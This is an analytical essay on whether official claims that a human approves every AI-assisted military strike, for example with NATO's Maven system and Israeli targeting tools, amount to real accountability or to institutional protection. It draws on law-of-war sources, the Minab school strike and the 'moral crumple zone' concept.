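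In August 2025 more than 100 people took part in Maven training at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises. David promised that "we will be better and faster", according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025). The speakers again discussed decision-making without saying who would approve a target.

In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, an interview ahead of a conference on armoured vehicles in January 2026, David described AI as a "Digital Staff Officer" that combines data and presents a commander with several "pre-vetted" options. "The AI doesn't make the decision," he said, but it shortens the time a person needs to make a well-informed one. For uncrewed vehicles that accompany troops, he called for "always maintaining the human in the loop for lethal engagement". He also said that NATO was building an audit trail of where each piece of information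 came from and how software had processed it, so that commanders could explain their decisions.

David went further than Cooper by promising a means of examining the evidence as well as a person to authorise the strike. He did not say who vets the options before the commander sees them. A commander could make a real choice among three plans without ever learning of a fourth that the software discarded.

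NATO had by then installed Maven at SHAPE, its military headquarters in Belgium, and at a joint command in the Netherlands, but Vice Admiral Morley was more tentative. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said, according to Janes. He wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints. A few weeks before the system received full accreditation, David told the Brussels conference that his team was connecting "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", meaning the steps from detecting a target to striking it.

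Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, and David said the team could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". The Joint Warfare Centre's official account, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), includes remarks by a NATO assistant secretary general on data sharing, national sovereignty and trust. A German general described an exercise in which Maven automated the scripting and the opposing force's responses. None of them mentioned human approval, though NATO was clearing the system for real operations.

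The word "technical" partly explains the officials' silence. The milestone meant that the software met the command's requirements, and it did not certify the people using it or their procedures. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* omits the word, as other reports did, which makes the milestone sound broader. NATO's targeting doctrine predates Maven and already gives commanders the authority to approve targets, so the silence does not mean that the software decides. But NATO missed an obvious occasion to explain how commanders would use that authority with the new system.

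Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, one of David's officers and the task force's head of AI, described the human role quite differently in mid-2026. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lubecke says that machines must pass data directly to one another and that "the human can only get involved when they have to". Lubecke adds that people would keep "some agency" so they could change the outcome of a fight that was going badly.

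Lubecke was explaining why data has to move without delay, and he was looking ahead to what he called autonomous warfare. He was describing how data is passed on rather than how weapons are fired, but the data was meant to coordinate military effects, which include strikes. A person who steps in when things go badly is supervising a process, not approving each strike. His description is hard to reconcile with David's "always", and the two men worked in the same team of eight.

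At the end of November, NATO expected to extend Maven from its operational command to the rest of the organisation, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. David was worried about mid-ranking officers who preferred to "stick with the PowerPoint". He did not discuss the approval of strikes.

Allied Command Transformation, which develops NATO's future ways of fighting, makes the strongest institutional promise. It says its Next Generation Targeting system will speed up decisions "while ensuring human judgment remains the ultimate authority". The command expects the system to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 and to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. The project would give an "automated targeting system" the commander's intent, legal thresholds and the rules of engagement. This would spare staff some work and let headquarters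 "shrink staff sizes" while the remaining staff validated more targets.

A commander can keep ultimate authority while examining very little. If a headquarters halved its staff and doubled the number of targets they validated, each target would get a quarter of the staff time. Software might make up for that by searching and sorting, but the staff would then depend on it for work they used to do themselves.

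### German and British assurances

Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, made a broader promise in March 2026. Siebold reported for Reuters, in *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making*, that Freuding saw AI only as an adviser. "The task of taking analytical and balanced decisions," Freuding said, "will always remain with the human, with the soldier."

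The word "analytical" implies that the soldier will examine the problem and not just authorise an answer. But Freuding was talking about wartime decisions in general, including the use of software that would study an enemy's past behaviour and recommend countermeasures. He did not say which soldier would approve a strike or whom that soldier would answer to. He also wanted AI to speed up work that now occupies hundreds of people for days, and much of that work is presumably analysis.

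Germany had not chosen a product when Freuding spoke, so nobody could check his assurance against practice. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the German armed forces were doing without Maven by October. German officers in NATO posts may use it anyway, and a German general commands the centre in Norway that builds it into exercises. Freuding's assurance may therefore matter most to soldiers in headquarters he does not run.

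Britain puts more emphasis on accountability for the result. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a guide to British defence policy, states that humans "must always remain ultimately accountable" for the ethical and lawful use of AI. It calls for clearly defined lines of control, accountability and "risk ownership", which is more than NATO's principle requires. A British officer in a NATO post would still need to know whether those lines ran to London, the NATO commander or both.

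### Alliance policy and individual views

Only the two AI strategies, the autonomy plan and the review board's terms are alliance policy. Allied Command Transformation's page describes one command's plans for a project. David and Lubecke know how their team uses Maven, but their interviews do not bind NATO's 32 member governments. Freuding can speak for the German army but not for NATO.

In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) proposes that NATO train commanders, lawyers and politicians to be "comfortable with limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Hart, a retired Royal Air Force intelligence officer, now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and his plan would require large amounts of it. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany published the article. NATO accredits the centre, but it is outside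 the alliance's command structure and its authors do not set policy.

Hart writes that NATO struggled to strike 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and that a war against an equal would require hundreds. He argues that some targets, such as enemy artillery and missile launchers, would need a response faster than any person could decide. He proposes a "command rheostat", with tight human control over strategic targets and full autonomy for some tactical ones when conditions demand it. The claim that a human approves every strike would be false under this system, but a person would still have decided how much autonomy to give the machine and could be held responsible for that decision.

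Meerveld and Lindelauf conclude nearly the opposite about intense combat, where they think law and ethics require full human control. NATO's principle does not settle the disagreement, since both sides could say they were applying "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Hart does not speak for the centre either. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) summarise the centre's own AI handbook in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*. The handbook presents AI as support for human judgment and warns against trusting its output too readily. "AI systems do not bear accountability; humans do," they write. But the handbook accepts a human "on the loop", who supervises a system and can intervene, as an alternative to a human in the loop.

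### Whom an approver would answer to

A Danish colonel in a NATO headquarters might approve a target that staff found with Maven, using British imagery, and a Norwegian aircraft might then bomb it. NATO owns its Maven software, controls the updates and keeps the data on its own servers, according to AFCEA's interviews with David and Palantir. Britain sets the conditions on its imagery, and Lubecke said Maven can keep an image out of the targeting process altogether if a nation marks it "not for targeting". Norway could refuse the mission, because governments keep full command of the forces they lend to NATO. Palantir places responsibility for how forces use the output "with the military organisation", MyJoyOnline reports. If the bomb kills the wrong people, the Norwegian government can truthfully say that someone from another country approved the target.

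The colonel would answer to superiors in NATO, up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who answers to the member governments. They could demand an explanation and press for the colonel's removal, but NATO has no criminal court. Denmark could discipline or prosecute the colonel, and its parliament could question the defence minister. Norway's parliament could ask its own minister why the crew accepted the target, but it could not compel a Danish officer to testify.

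Punishment is therefore mainly a matter for Denmark, but NATO holds the best evidence. The audit trail David described could show what information the colonel had, but a Danish prosecutor would presumably need NATO's permission to use it, and Britain's as well for the imagery. The principles of responsible use contain no rule for this, but NATO could agree in advance which country investigates and guarantee it the records.

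Approving a target is simpler in some cases when a country buys its own system. Poland has signed a contract for its own copy of Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). A Polish officer could use it to approve a target for Polish artillery and answer only to Polish authorities. But David wants to connect sensors and weapons across the alliance. If one country's staff can send a target directly to another country's guns, the two governments will have to agree on whose officer must examine it.

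## The view that the claim reports real answerability

Many military lawyers and officers think the claim of human approval describes how armed forces work. Commanders decide on strikes and the law binds them when they do, so an official who says that a human decides is telling the public who is responsible. On this view, the claim also prevents commanders from excusing a bad strike by saying that the machine chose the target.

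### From the law to a commander

The law of war places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take all feasible steps to confirm that the target is a military one. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign. Since 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has similarly addressed "persons who plan, authorize or make other decisions" in attacks, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, these people must presume that a person or object is protected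 unless the available information indicates a military target.

All of these duties still apply when a military uses AI. As the commentator Davit Khachatryan points out, the UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that the law of war applies at every stage of military AI's life cycle.

The US Army's targeting manual makes commanders the final authority on targeting and on how much risk to accept, according to Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI. In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), he writes that machines may help with detection, "but they do not inherit command responsibility." Fecteau was giving his personal opinion, but the IDF's published procedure also leaves the decision to an operational commander.

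A program could not take over this role even if a government wanted it to, because it holds no rank and owes no duties, and no court can imprison it. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) think the present law leaves a dangerous gap, but they agree with its defenders on this point. They argue that software has no intent, so prosecutors must look for the people who are to blame.

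Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point and former US Air Force lawyer, makes the most careful case for this view in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the two systems and discusses them only in the abstract. He thinks they help analysts find information they would otherwise miss, so failing to use them might sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. But he says neither system relieves analysts or anyone else of the duty to make reasonable decisions. If Schmitt is right, AI makes commanders answerable for more, because they have less excuse for overlooking information when they have better access to it.

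A public statement can reinforce a commander's answerability. If officials left it unclear who decides, a commander could say after a disaster that he had only followed the system. That defence is much harder to make once the government has announced that the decision is his. A commander who expects to take the blame probably also reads the file more carefully. This is an argument from incentives, though, and nobody has shown that the announcements have this effect.

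### Review by several people

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli legal researchers, add that the commander does not decide alone. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), they respond to +972's report that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed. They call the report alarming if accurate, but argue that it describes only a very early step. They say the proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal and operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise it and sometimes reject it. Mimran later repeated the argument in *JUSTICE* and wrote that the lawyers check the facts as well as the legality of an attack. Schmitt also thinks critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context, since most professional forces verify a target in a series of steps.

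If review works like this, a commander can reasonably trust a file that several specialists have checked for errors. The claim of human approval also becomes more modest and more believable, because the commander's signature is the final step in work done by other people.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott considers it implausible that lawyers in the target room could have reviewed targets diligently at the pace of the Israeli campaign. The Israeli Air Force announced that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran had told Elliott that the responsible command would have at most about 50 lawyers. Allowing for shifts and other work, Elliott assumes that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. With one lawyer per target and no breaks, a lawyer would have had roughly 17 minutes for each. The estimate is rough, and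 the air force had presumably checked some of the targets before the war, but 17 minutes is little time to establish who is in a building.

In a comment on the article, a former US military lawyer named Cox replied that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file. Cox had reviewed thousands, and called such review a "best practice when feasible", which it often isn't in large-scale combat. This answers the charge of illegality, but it weakens the argument Cox was defending. Mimran and Dahan argue that a hasty analyst is no reason to worry because lawyers also review the files, and they say this review should take place "without exceptions". Cox also recalled several occasions when raising a legal concern had prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. If lawyers catch such errors, a wrong target is more likely to get through in a busy week when they skip files.

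Extra reviewers help only if they have information that the first one lacked. Orenstein makes this point in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, which discusses the strike on the school in Minab. American forces have military lawyers at each level of the targeting process, but a lawyer who relied on the same outdated classification as everyone else would not have noticed that it was wrong. Mimran and Dahan also worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. They think officers will find it hard to avoid in intense fighting.

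Layered review also improves accuracy more than answerability, because each person who checks a file can later say that the others had checked it too. The commander can cite the lawyer's approval, the lawyer can cite the analyst's facts, and the analyst can cite the program.

### Errors that began with people

Defenders also argue that critics blame AI for mistakes people made. According to press reports that Just Security summarises, a preliminary US inquiry traced the Minab strike to a label in a Defense Intelligence Agency database from when the building belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had since been a school for about a decade, with its own fence, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Officials thought AI was unlikely to have caused the error. Orenstein compares the case with the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade,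 which reportedly resulted from an outdated map.

Fecteau also attributes the Minab strike to flawed intelligence and "the fog of war". The fog of war is a weak explanation, because the strike came on the first day of a war that the United States had spent a long time preparing. Boothby (2026), a retired senior legal officer of the Royal Air Force who is not hostile to the military, points out in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that planners had every opportunity to choose that day's targets with the greatest care. Fecteau also says that people had validated the target with satellite imagery, but the reports behind Orenstein's account say that officers never compared the label with current images. If Fecteau is right, several people looked at a building with a sports field and still approved it as a target, which is worse for the layered-review argument than if nobody had looked.

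Human and machine errors can also be hard to separate. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* criticises the American explanation, arguing that AI systems shape how people process intelligence. For example, an analyst may forget to update a label, and a program may then present the old label alongside fresh data as if both were current. Orenstein suggests that something similar may have happened at Minab, but this was still unresolved in March.

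Even if the defenders are right that the error was entirely human, the person who made it was probably an analyst who left an entry unchanged years earlier, and the commander who approved the strike may never have heard of that analyst. Evidence that people cause most errors shows that someone is responsible for them, but that person may not be the approver.

Wolf shows that before an approver sees anything, people have already determined which groups are lawful targets, chosen a method for sorting individuals into those groups, and selected the features the software will look for. Wolf argues that armed forces must take precautions against error at all of these stages, as well as when they classify and locate a particular person. The words "those who plan or decide" might cover the officers who make these earlier choices. If so, the law applies to more people than the claim of human approval,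 which draws attention only to the final approver.

### When a responsible commander is not liable

The defenders' argument shows that software cannot be responsible for a strike. It does not follow that the approver is responsible, because it may be that nobody is. Whether an approver will be held legally accountable depends on what they knew, what they could have found out, and which offence a prosecutor pursues.

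Lawyers measure a commander's decision against what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Boothby stresses that this standard has two parts. Attackers must obtain as much relevant information as possible beforehand, so a commander who could easily have checked and didn't cannot plead ignorance. Investigators must judge the decision on the information the planners had, not facts that emerged later. A commander who made the proper checks and reached the wrong conclusion may therefore have acted lawfully. The standard is fair because honest people deceived by the enemy would otherwise be treated as criminals.

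What is reasonable is much harder to judge when the information consists of a program's recommendation. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes an imaginary commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target. An ally's system proposed the target with a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander's lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The reasonable-commander test still applies, but no published Australian doctrine explains how to apply it to a recommendation that the commander cannot fully audit. The article proposes that the lawyer ask every time whether they have enough evidence, independent of the AI, that the target is lawful. If armies made that question a rule, investigators would have something definite to check.

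Without such a rule, commanders regain much of the excuse that the claim was supposed to remove. They can no longer say that the machine decided, but they can still say that it gave them wrong information they had good reason to believe, much as commanders misled by a human informant can. Scharf and Bazzy reply that commanders have a duty to seek out information and may not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances, and that this should apply to software too. That is sensible, but it still protects anyone whose reliance was reasonable.

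War-crimes law protects commanders even more. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) explains that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The statute normally requires both intent and knowledge, and knowledge means awareness of the relevant facts or of what will normally result from one's actions. A commander who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks lacks that knowledge. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, but Orenstein says the country accepts much of the treaty's substance as customary law.

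Lawyers disagree about how careless a commander must be before this protection fails. Orenstein thinks that under the Rome Statute even gross negligence is not enough. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that a reckless attack, in which the commander knows there is a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school. On the stricter views, an officer who approves whatever the software proposes might be in legal danger, particularly after warnings that it makes mistakes, but one who trusted it in good faith would not be.

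Khyati Singh, a researcher in New Delhi, makes nearly the opposite complaint in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026). She writes that the law places "the entire burden on the final operator", who may lack the time or information to contest a confident recommendation. Her claim exaggerates the legal danger, since lack of knowledge is often the operator's best defence in a criminal trial. But an operator can still suffer from being the only person the government has singled out. The public may hold operators responsible for a strike even though no court will convict or clear them.

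### One strike, several ways to answer for it

Defenders of the claim reasonably reply that prosecution for war crimes was never meant to be the only form of accountability. Armies discipline their members, superiors can be liable for what their subordinates do, and states are responsible for the conduct of their armed forces.

Scharf and Bazzy's article begins with software flagging a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat signature and activity. Missiles hit it within minutes, but the building was a shelter for displaced families. Suppose that an American colonel approved the strike, sincerely believing that the building was a weapons store. An analyst had read the software's summary and agreed with it, and a lawyer had seen nothing wrong with the file. Two weeks earlier, however, an aid agency had sent the shelter's coordinates to the colonel's headquarters,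 where a staff officer saved them in a database that the software did not search.

A war-crimes prosecution would probably fail because the colonel, while intending to destroy the building, thought it contained weapons. The case would be stronger if the analyst had mentioned children in the yard and the colonel had approved the strike without asking about them. A prosecutor could then argue that the colonel knew about the children or, in a legal system that accepts recklessness, ignored an obvious risk.

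Military discipline offers better prospects. Just Security recommends Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which makes dereliction of duty an offence. A prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, and negligence is enough. The most likely defendant is the staff officer who misfiled the coordinates. The colonel would be at risk only if the colonel's duties included making sure that someone had checked for protected sites. If nobody had been assigned to connect the two databases, there might be no defendant. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian engineer who had designed the search.

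Superiors could also reprimand the colonel or remove them from command, which requires less proof than a trial. This might be the quickest consequence and the one most likely to make other commanders careful. But if the army did it quietly, nobody outside would learn why the families died.

The doctrine of command responsibility would not make the general above the colonel liable, however badly he had run the headquarters. Under it, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower threshold than intent, so the doctrine appeals to people who want to hold senior officers to account. But it requires a crime by a subordinate, and the colonel's honest mistake was not a crime.

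Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close that gap by treating the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure that it was properly designed and tested, much as they must train soldiers, and step in when it went wrong. The general, who is not liable under current law, could then be held liable for deploying a system that had no access to the list of shelters. Developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too. The proposal puts pressure on the people best placed to prevent the error, but a serious weakness is that the general's liability depends on a crime by the subordinate. Software without intent can't commit a war crime in the ordinary sense, so judges would have to invent that crime. Mimran and Dahan oppose criminal liability for designers because they regard the military commander as the ultimate decision-maker.

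State responsibility is the strongest of the defenders' replies. As Schmitt notes, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their authority. Pacholska turns to the state in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) because some military AI makes it difficult to hold individuals responsible. In the shelter case, nobody would have to prove what the colonel was thinking. One part of the headquarters had the coordinates, so the United States would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible to verify the target. American lawyers might still dispute the violation, since the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough. The families would normally also need their own government to take up the claim.

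State responsibility gives little support to the claim of human approval, though. The United States would be just as responsible, and the families' case just as strong, if an autonomous weapon had picked the building and no colonel had been involved.

The claim is most useful in an official inquiry, where investigators can question the colonel whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Boothby considers states obliged to investigate an attack like the one on Minab. He thinks an inquiry should establish, among other things, who decided on the attack, which sources the planners left out and why, and whether any doubts reached the people making the decision. He wants investigators who had no part in the events, and he wants the findings published as far as national security allows. In such an inquiry, the colonel would have to explain why nobody checked the list of shelters, and "the software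 flagged it" would not be an adequate answer.

But officials who say that a human decides are not promising to investigate mistakes, and some scholars who stress the commander's authority doubt that mistakes usually lead to much accountability. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Mimran, Dahan and two colleagues write that a human presence is crucial for accountability and that an IDF commander must authorise every target. They also concede that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology.

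## The view that the claim protects institutions

Mimran and his colleagues concede that battlefield mistakes lead to little accountability. If they are right, an official's assurance that a human decides does not mean that anyone will answer for the result. Critics think the officials who give this assurance are protecting the institutions they speak for.

Critics make two arguments for this view and often conflate them. The first is that the claim reassures the public before a strike. People who hear that a human approves every target assume that someone is taking care, so they ask fewer questions about the software. The second is that when a strike goes wrong, blame falls on whoever approved it rather than on the people who bought the software and decided how heavily to use it. Either argument could be right without the other. A government could falsely reassure its public for years without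 ever punishing an approver, and a captain could take the blame for a general's decision even in a country where nobody believed the reassurance.

### Approval as evidence of care

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, makes the argument about reassurance in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026). She was responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. She thinks the refusal may have ethical value but also encourages people to treat a human's authorisation as the main safeguard.

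Her first premise is that deciding whether a target is lawful often requires a person to understand the particular situation. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part, and no fixed list of features can settle whether somebody is taking part now. Her second is that software which generates target profiles deprives operators of the context they need. It selects features that go together in the data, which may not be the features that matter in law, and presents a person or building as a target ready to strike. Her third, drawn from research on military legitimacy, is that the public accepts how a war is fought when it sees soldiers exercising "due care" to avoid harming civilians. Her fourth is that militaries present the operator's authorisation as proof of this care. If all four premises hold, people accept the strikes because of a judgment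 that the operator was in no position to make, and Villar calls the resulting legitimacy illusory.

The second premise is the doubtful one, and Villar states it inconsistently. She first says that target profiles "may impede" an operator's judgment, but by the end she says they prevent it. The stronger claim is wrong in general, because an operator who receives a profile can still open the drone footage and intercepted calls behind it, as the IDF says its analysts must. Villar also accepts that people can judge lawfully when software only displays what it has gathered. So whether approval shows care depends less on the type of software than on whether the operator checks the evidence behind its conclusion and has time to do so.

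Her claim that the growing use of decision-support systems is an attempt to legitimise controversial weapons is also weak. Militaries were using such systems in the 1970s, and General Votel wanted AI because his staff could not read all the intelligence they had. But her argument doesn't depend on officials' motives, because an official can sincerely believe that operators check every target and still give the public a false assurance.

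Defenders of the claim can accept much of this and use it to demand more of commanders. Filler (2026) does so in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter written in a personal capacity for a US military study centre. He agrees that requiring a human in the loop is meaningless if the human only follows a procedure, but he blames the commander for that, because trusting an algorithm without questioning it is no better than ordering fire on an unverified report. A commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". Filler adds that commanders are also responsible for the consequences of rejecting the software. In his view, if a less proven but more precise AI tool is available under tight constraints, a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process because it is more predictable accepts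 foreseeable and avoidable harm.

This is a good standard, but the public would need to know whether commanders meet it. An army could publish how it tests their understanding of the software and what share fail. Filler also thinks that people exercise most of their control before an operation, through testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do, and that a last-second chance to intervene is often worth little. That may well be true of fast-moving combat, but an official who says that a human makes the final decision on each strike is telling the public something different.

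### Oversight rules and the leaders who chose the software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes a broader argument about civilian government. Green, then at the University of Michigan, studied 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. His examples come from courts, police forces and welfare offices.

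Green starts from the evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can make them trust wrong answers more. When they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the outcome worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) similarly warns that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. Green then argues that policymakers allow the use of algorithms they would otherwise consider too flawed or too controversial because they expect a human to catch the errors. He concludes that the policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without reliably reducing the harm.

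Green adds that agency leaders choose an algorithm, decide what it is for and set up the work around it, while the front-line employee who signs off on its output has little power over any of this. If the employee is officially in charge, however, the employee is the obvious person to blame. Green thinks this would let leaders escape some accountability even if human oversight worked well. Better training for operators would therefore answer his first complaint but not this one.

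In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, in sentencing. Judges had to keep their own discretion and see a list of concerns about the program. The court upheld the sentence of one defendant, Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without his score. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Likewise, Maven can improve a commander's decisions only by changing some of them. If its recommendations change whom the commander strikes, "a human decided" is only part of the explanation. That influence needn't be sinister, since a trusted intelligence officer influences a commander too, but an official who wanted to inform the public would describe it.

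A wrongful arrest in Detroit is a closer parallel to a wrongful strike. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong image. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated properly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put a tool with that record into use.

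Green thinks that this arrangement lets governments praise the algorithm's abilities when they promote it and point to the human when someone criticises it. Austria's employment service, for example, advertised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but defended it as a mere "second opinion". In his video of 11 March, Admiral Cooper said both that AI turned hours or days of work into seconds and that humans made the final decisions. These statements are compatible if the software saved time only on sorting. If it also cut the time spent on checking, the first statement undermines the second. Cooper did not say where the time was saved.

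Defenders can reasonably reply to Green that officers differ from welfare clerks because they train for these decisions and are bound by the law of war, and that several people may review a file. More importantly, evidence that people miss an algorithm's errors does not show that people do worse with the algorithm than without it. An army could accept everything Green says about oversight and still show that its software had reduced civilian deaths.

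Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get the justification approved in a public, democratic process. An army could present the sensitive parts to a parliamentary committee in private. The IDF offered no figures when it said that its tools reduce errors.

Green also mentions that results have improved in experiments when people reached a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. If Israeli analysts worked in that order, the complete match the IDF hopes for between them and Habsora would be real evidence of accuracy.

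### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

The argument about blame draws mainly on *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. She developed the idea from the history of autopilots. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) had found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation took over more of the humans' work.

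Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without those readings, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost the automatic protections that normally keep a pilot from stalling it. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air eventually became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

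French investigators attributed the crash to frozen tubes, poor feedback from the aircraft's systems, inadequate training and the crew's response. American news reports focused on the crew. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish examines the rules that made the pilots look like the only part that failed, without claiming that they flew well. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. No certificate covers how pilot and autopilot work together. American regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, and courts have upheld this for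 decades while software took over most of the flying. Officials who say that a commander makes the final decision put the commander in much the same position.

Her other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled it. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in the steam generator, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish observes that this phrase generally refers to operators, although designers and managers are human too. Her observation also applies to the defenders' point that people, not AI, caused the strike on the school in Minab. "People" could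 mean an analyst who left an old label in place or the leaders who never paid anyone to check old labels.

Operators sometimes escape blame for failures of this kind. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. The accidents also did not become public until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned the fault. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, and the operator is more exposed to blame if he seems to have been able to step in. The bombing of a school is sudden and highly publicised, and officials help make the operator seem able to step in when they tell the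 public that a human could always have said no.

For Elish, a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. A leader has to choose a scapegoat, but a crumple zone can work without anybody intending it, because the rules already specify who was in charge.

One reply is that the last person to act deserves the blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) defends a version of this for a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person, on the grounds that nothing would have happened if the commander had not chosen to press the button. An approver who could have refused does have a special responsibility, as the last person able to prevent the strike. But the strike also depended on the officer who put the target on the list and the one who decided what would count as enough evidence, and acting last does not necessarily give the approver the most control.

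Filler's better reply is that responsibility follows authority. The US Navy, for example, relieves a captain of command if her ship collides through negligence while she is asleep in her cabin, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. So the officer who sets an impossible pace should answer before the officer who approves targets at that pace, and nobody should be able to use a subordinate as a crumple zone. But Filler also warns that senior leaders can plead a lack of knowledge or control, which shifts blame to lower ranks and dilutes their own share. He and Elish largely agree about who should answer, but it remains disputed whether armed forces behave like the navy in his example.

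### Quotas, thresholds and tempo

Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, applies Elish's idea to military teams of people and AI (Devitt 2022). Armies tend to blame the killing of civilians on a few bad apples, who kill deliberately, or on soldiers who have snapped under the strain of war. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, her term for good soldiers whose institution has put them in situations where nobody could decide well.

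In her account, people deserve moral blame only if they knew the situation, were able to act on it and were free to choose. Those who acted on bad information do not deserve blame unless they kept themselves ignorant. An officer who gives nominal approval, without the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise, fails these conditions almost by definition. The two critical arguments are therefore connected, because the same defects that make an approval worthless as reassurance also weaken the case for blaming the officer.

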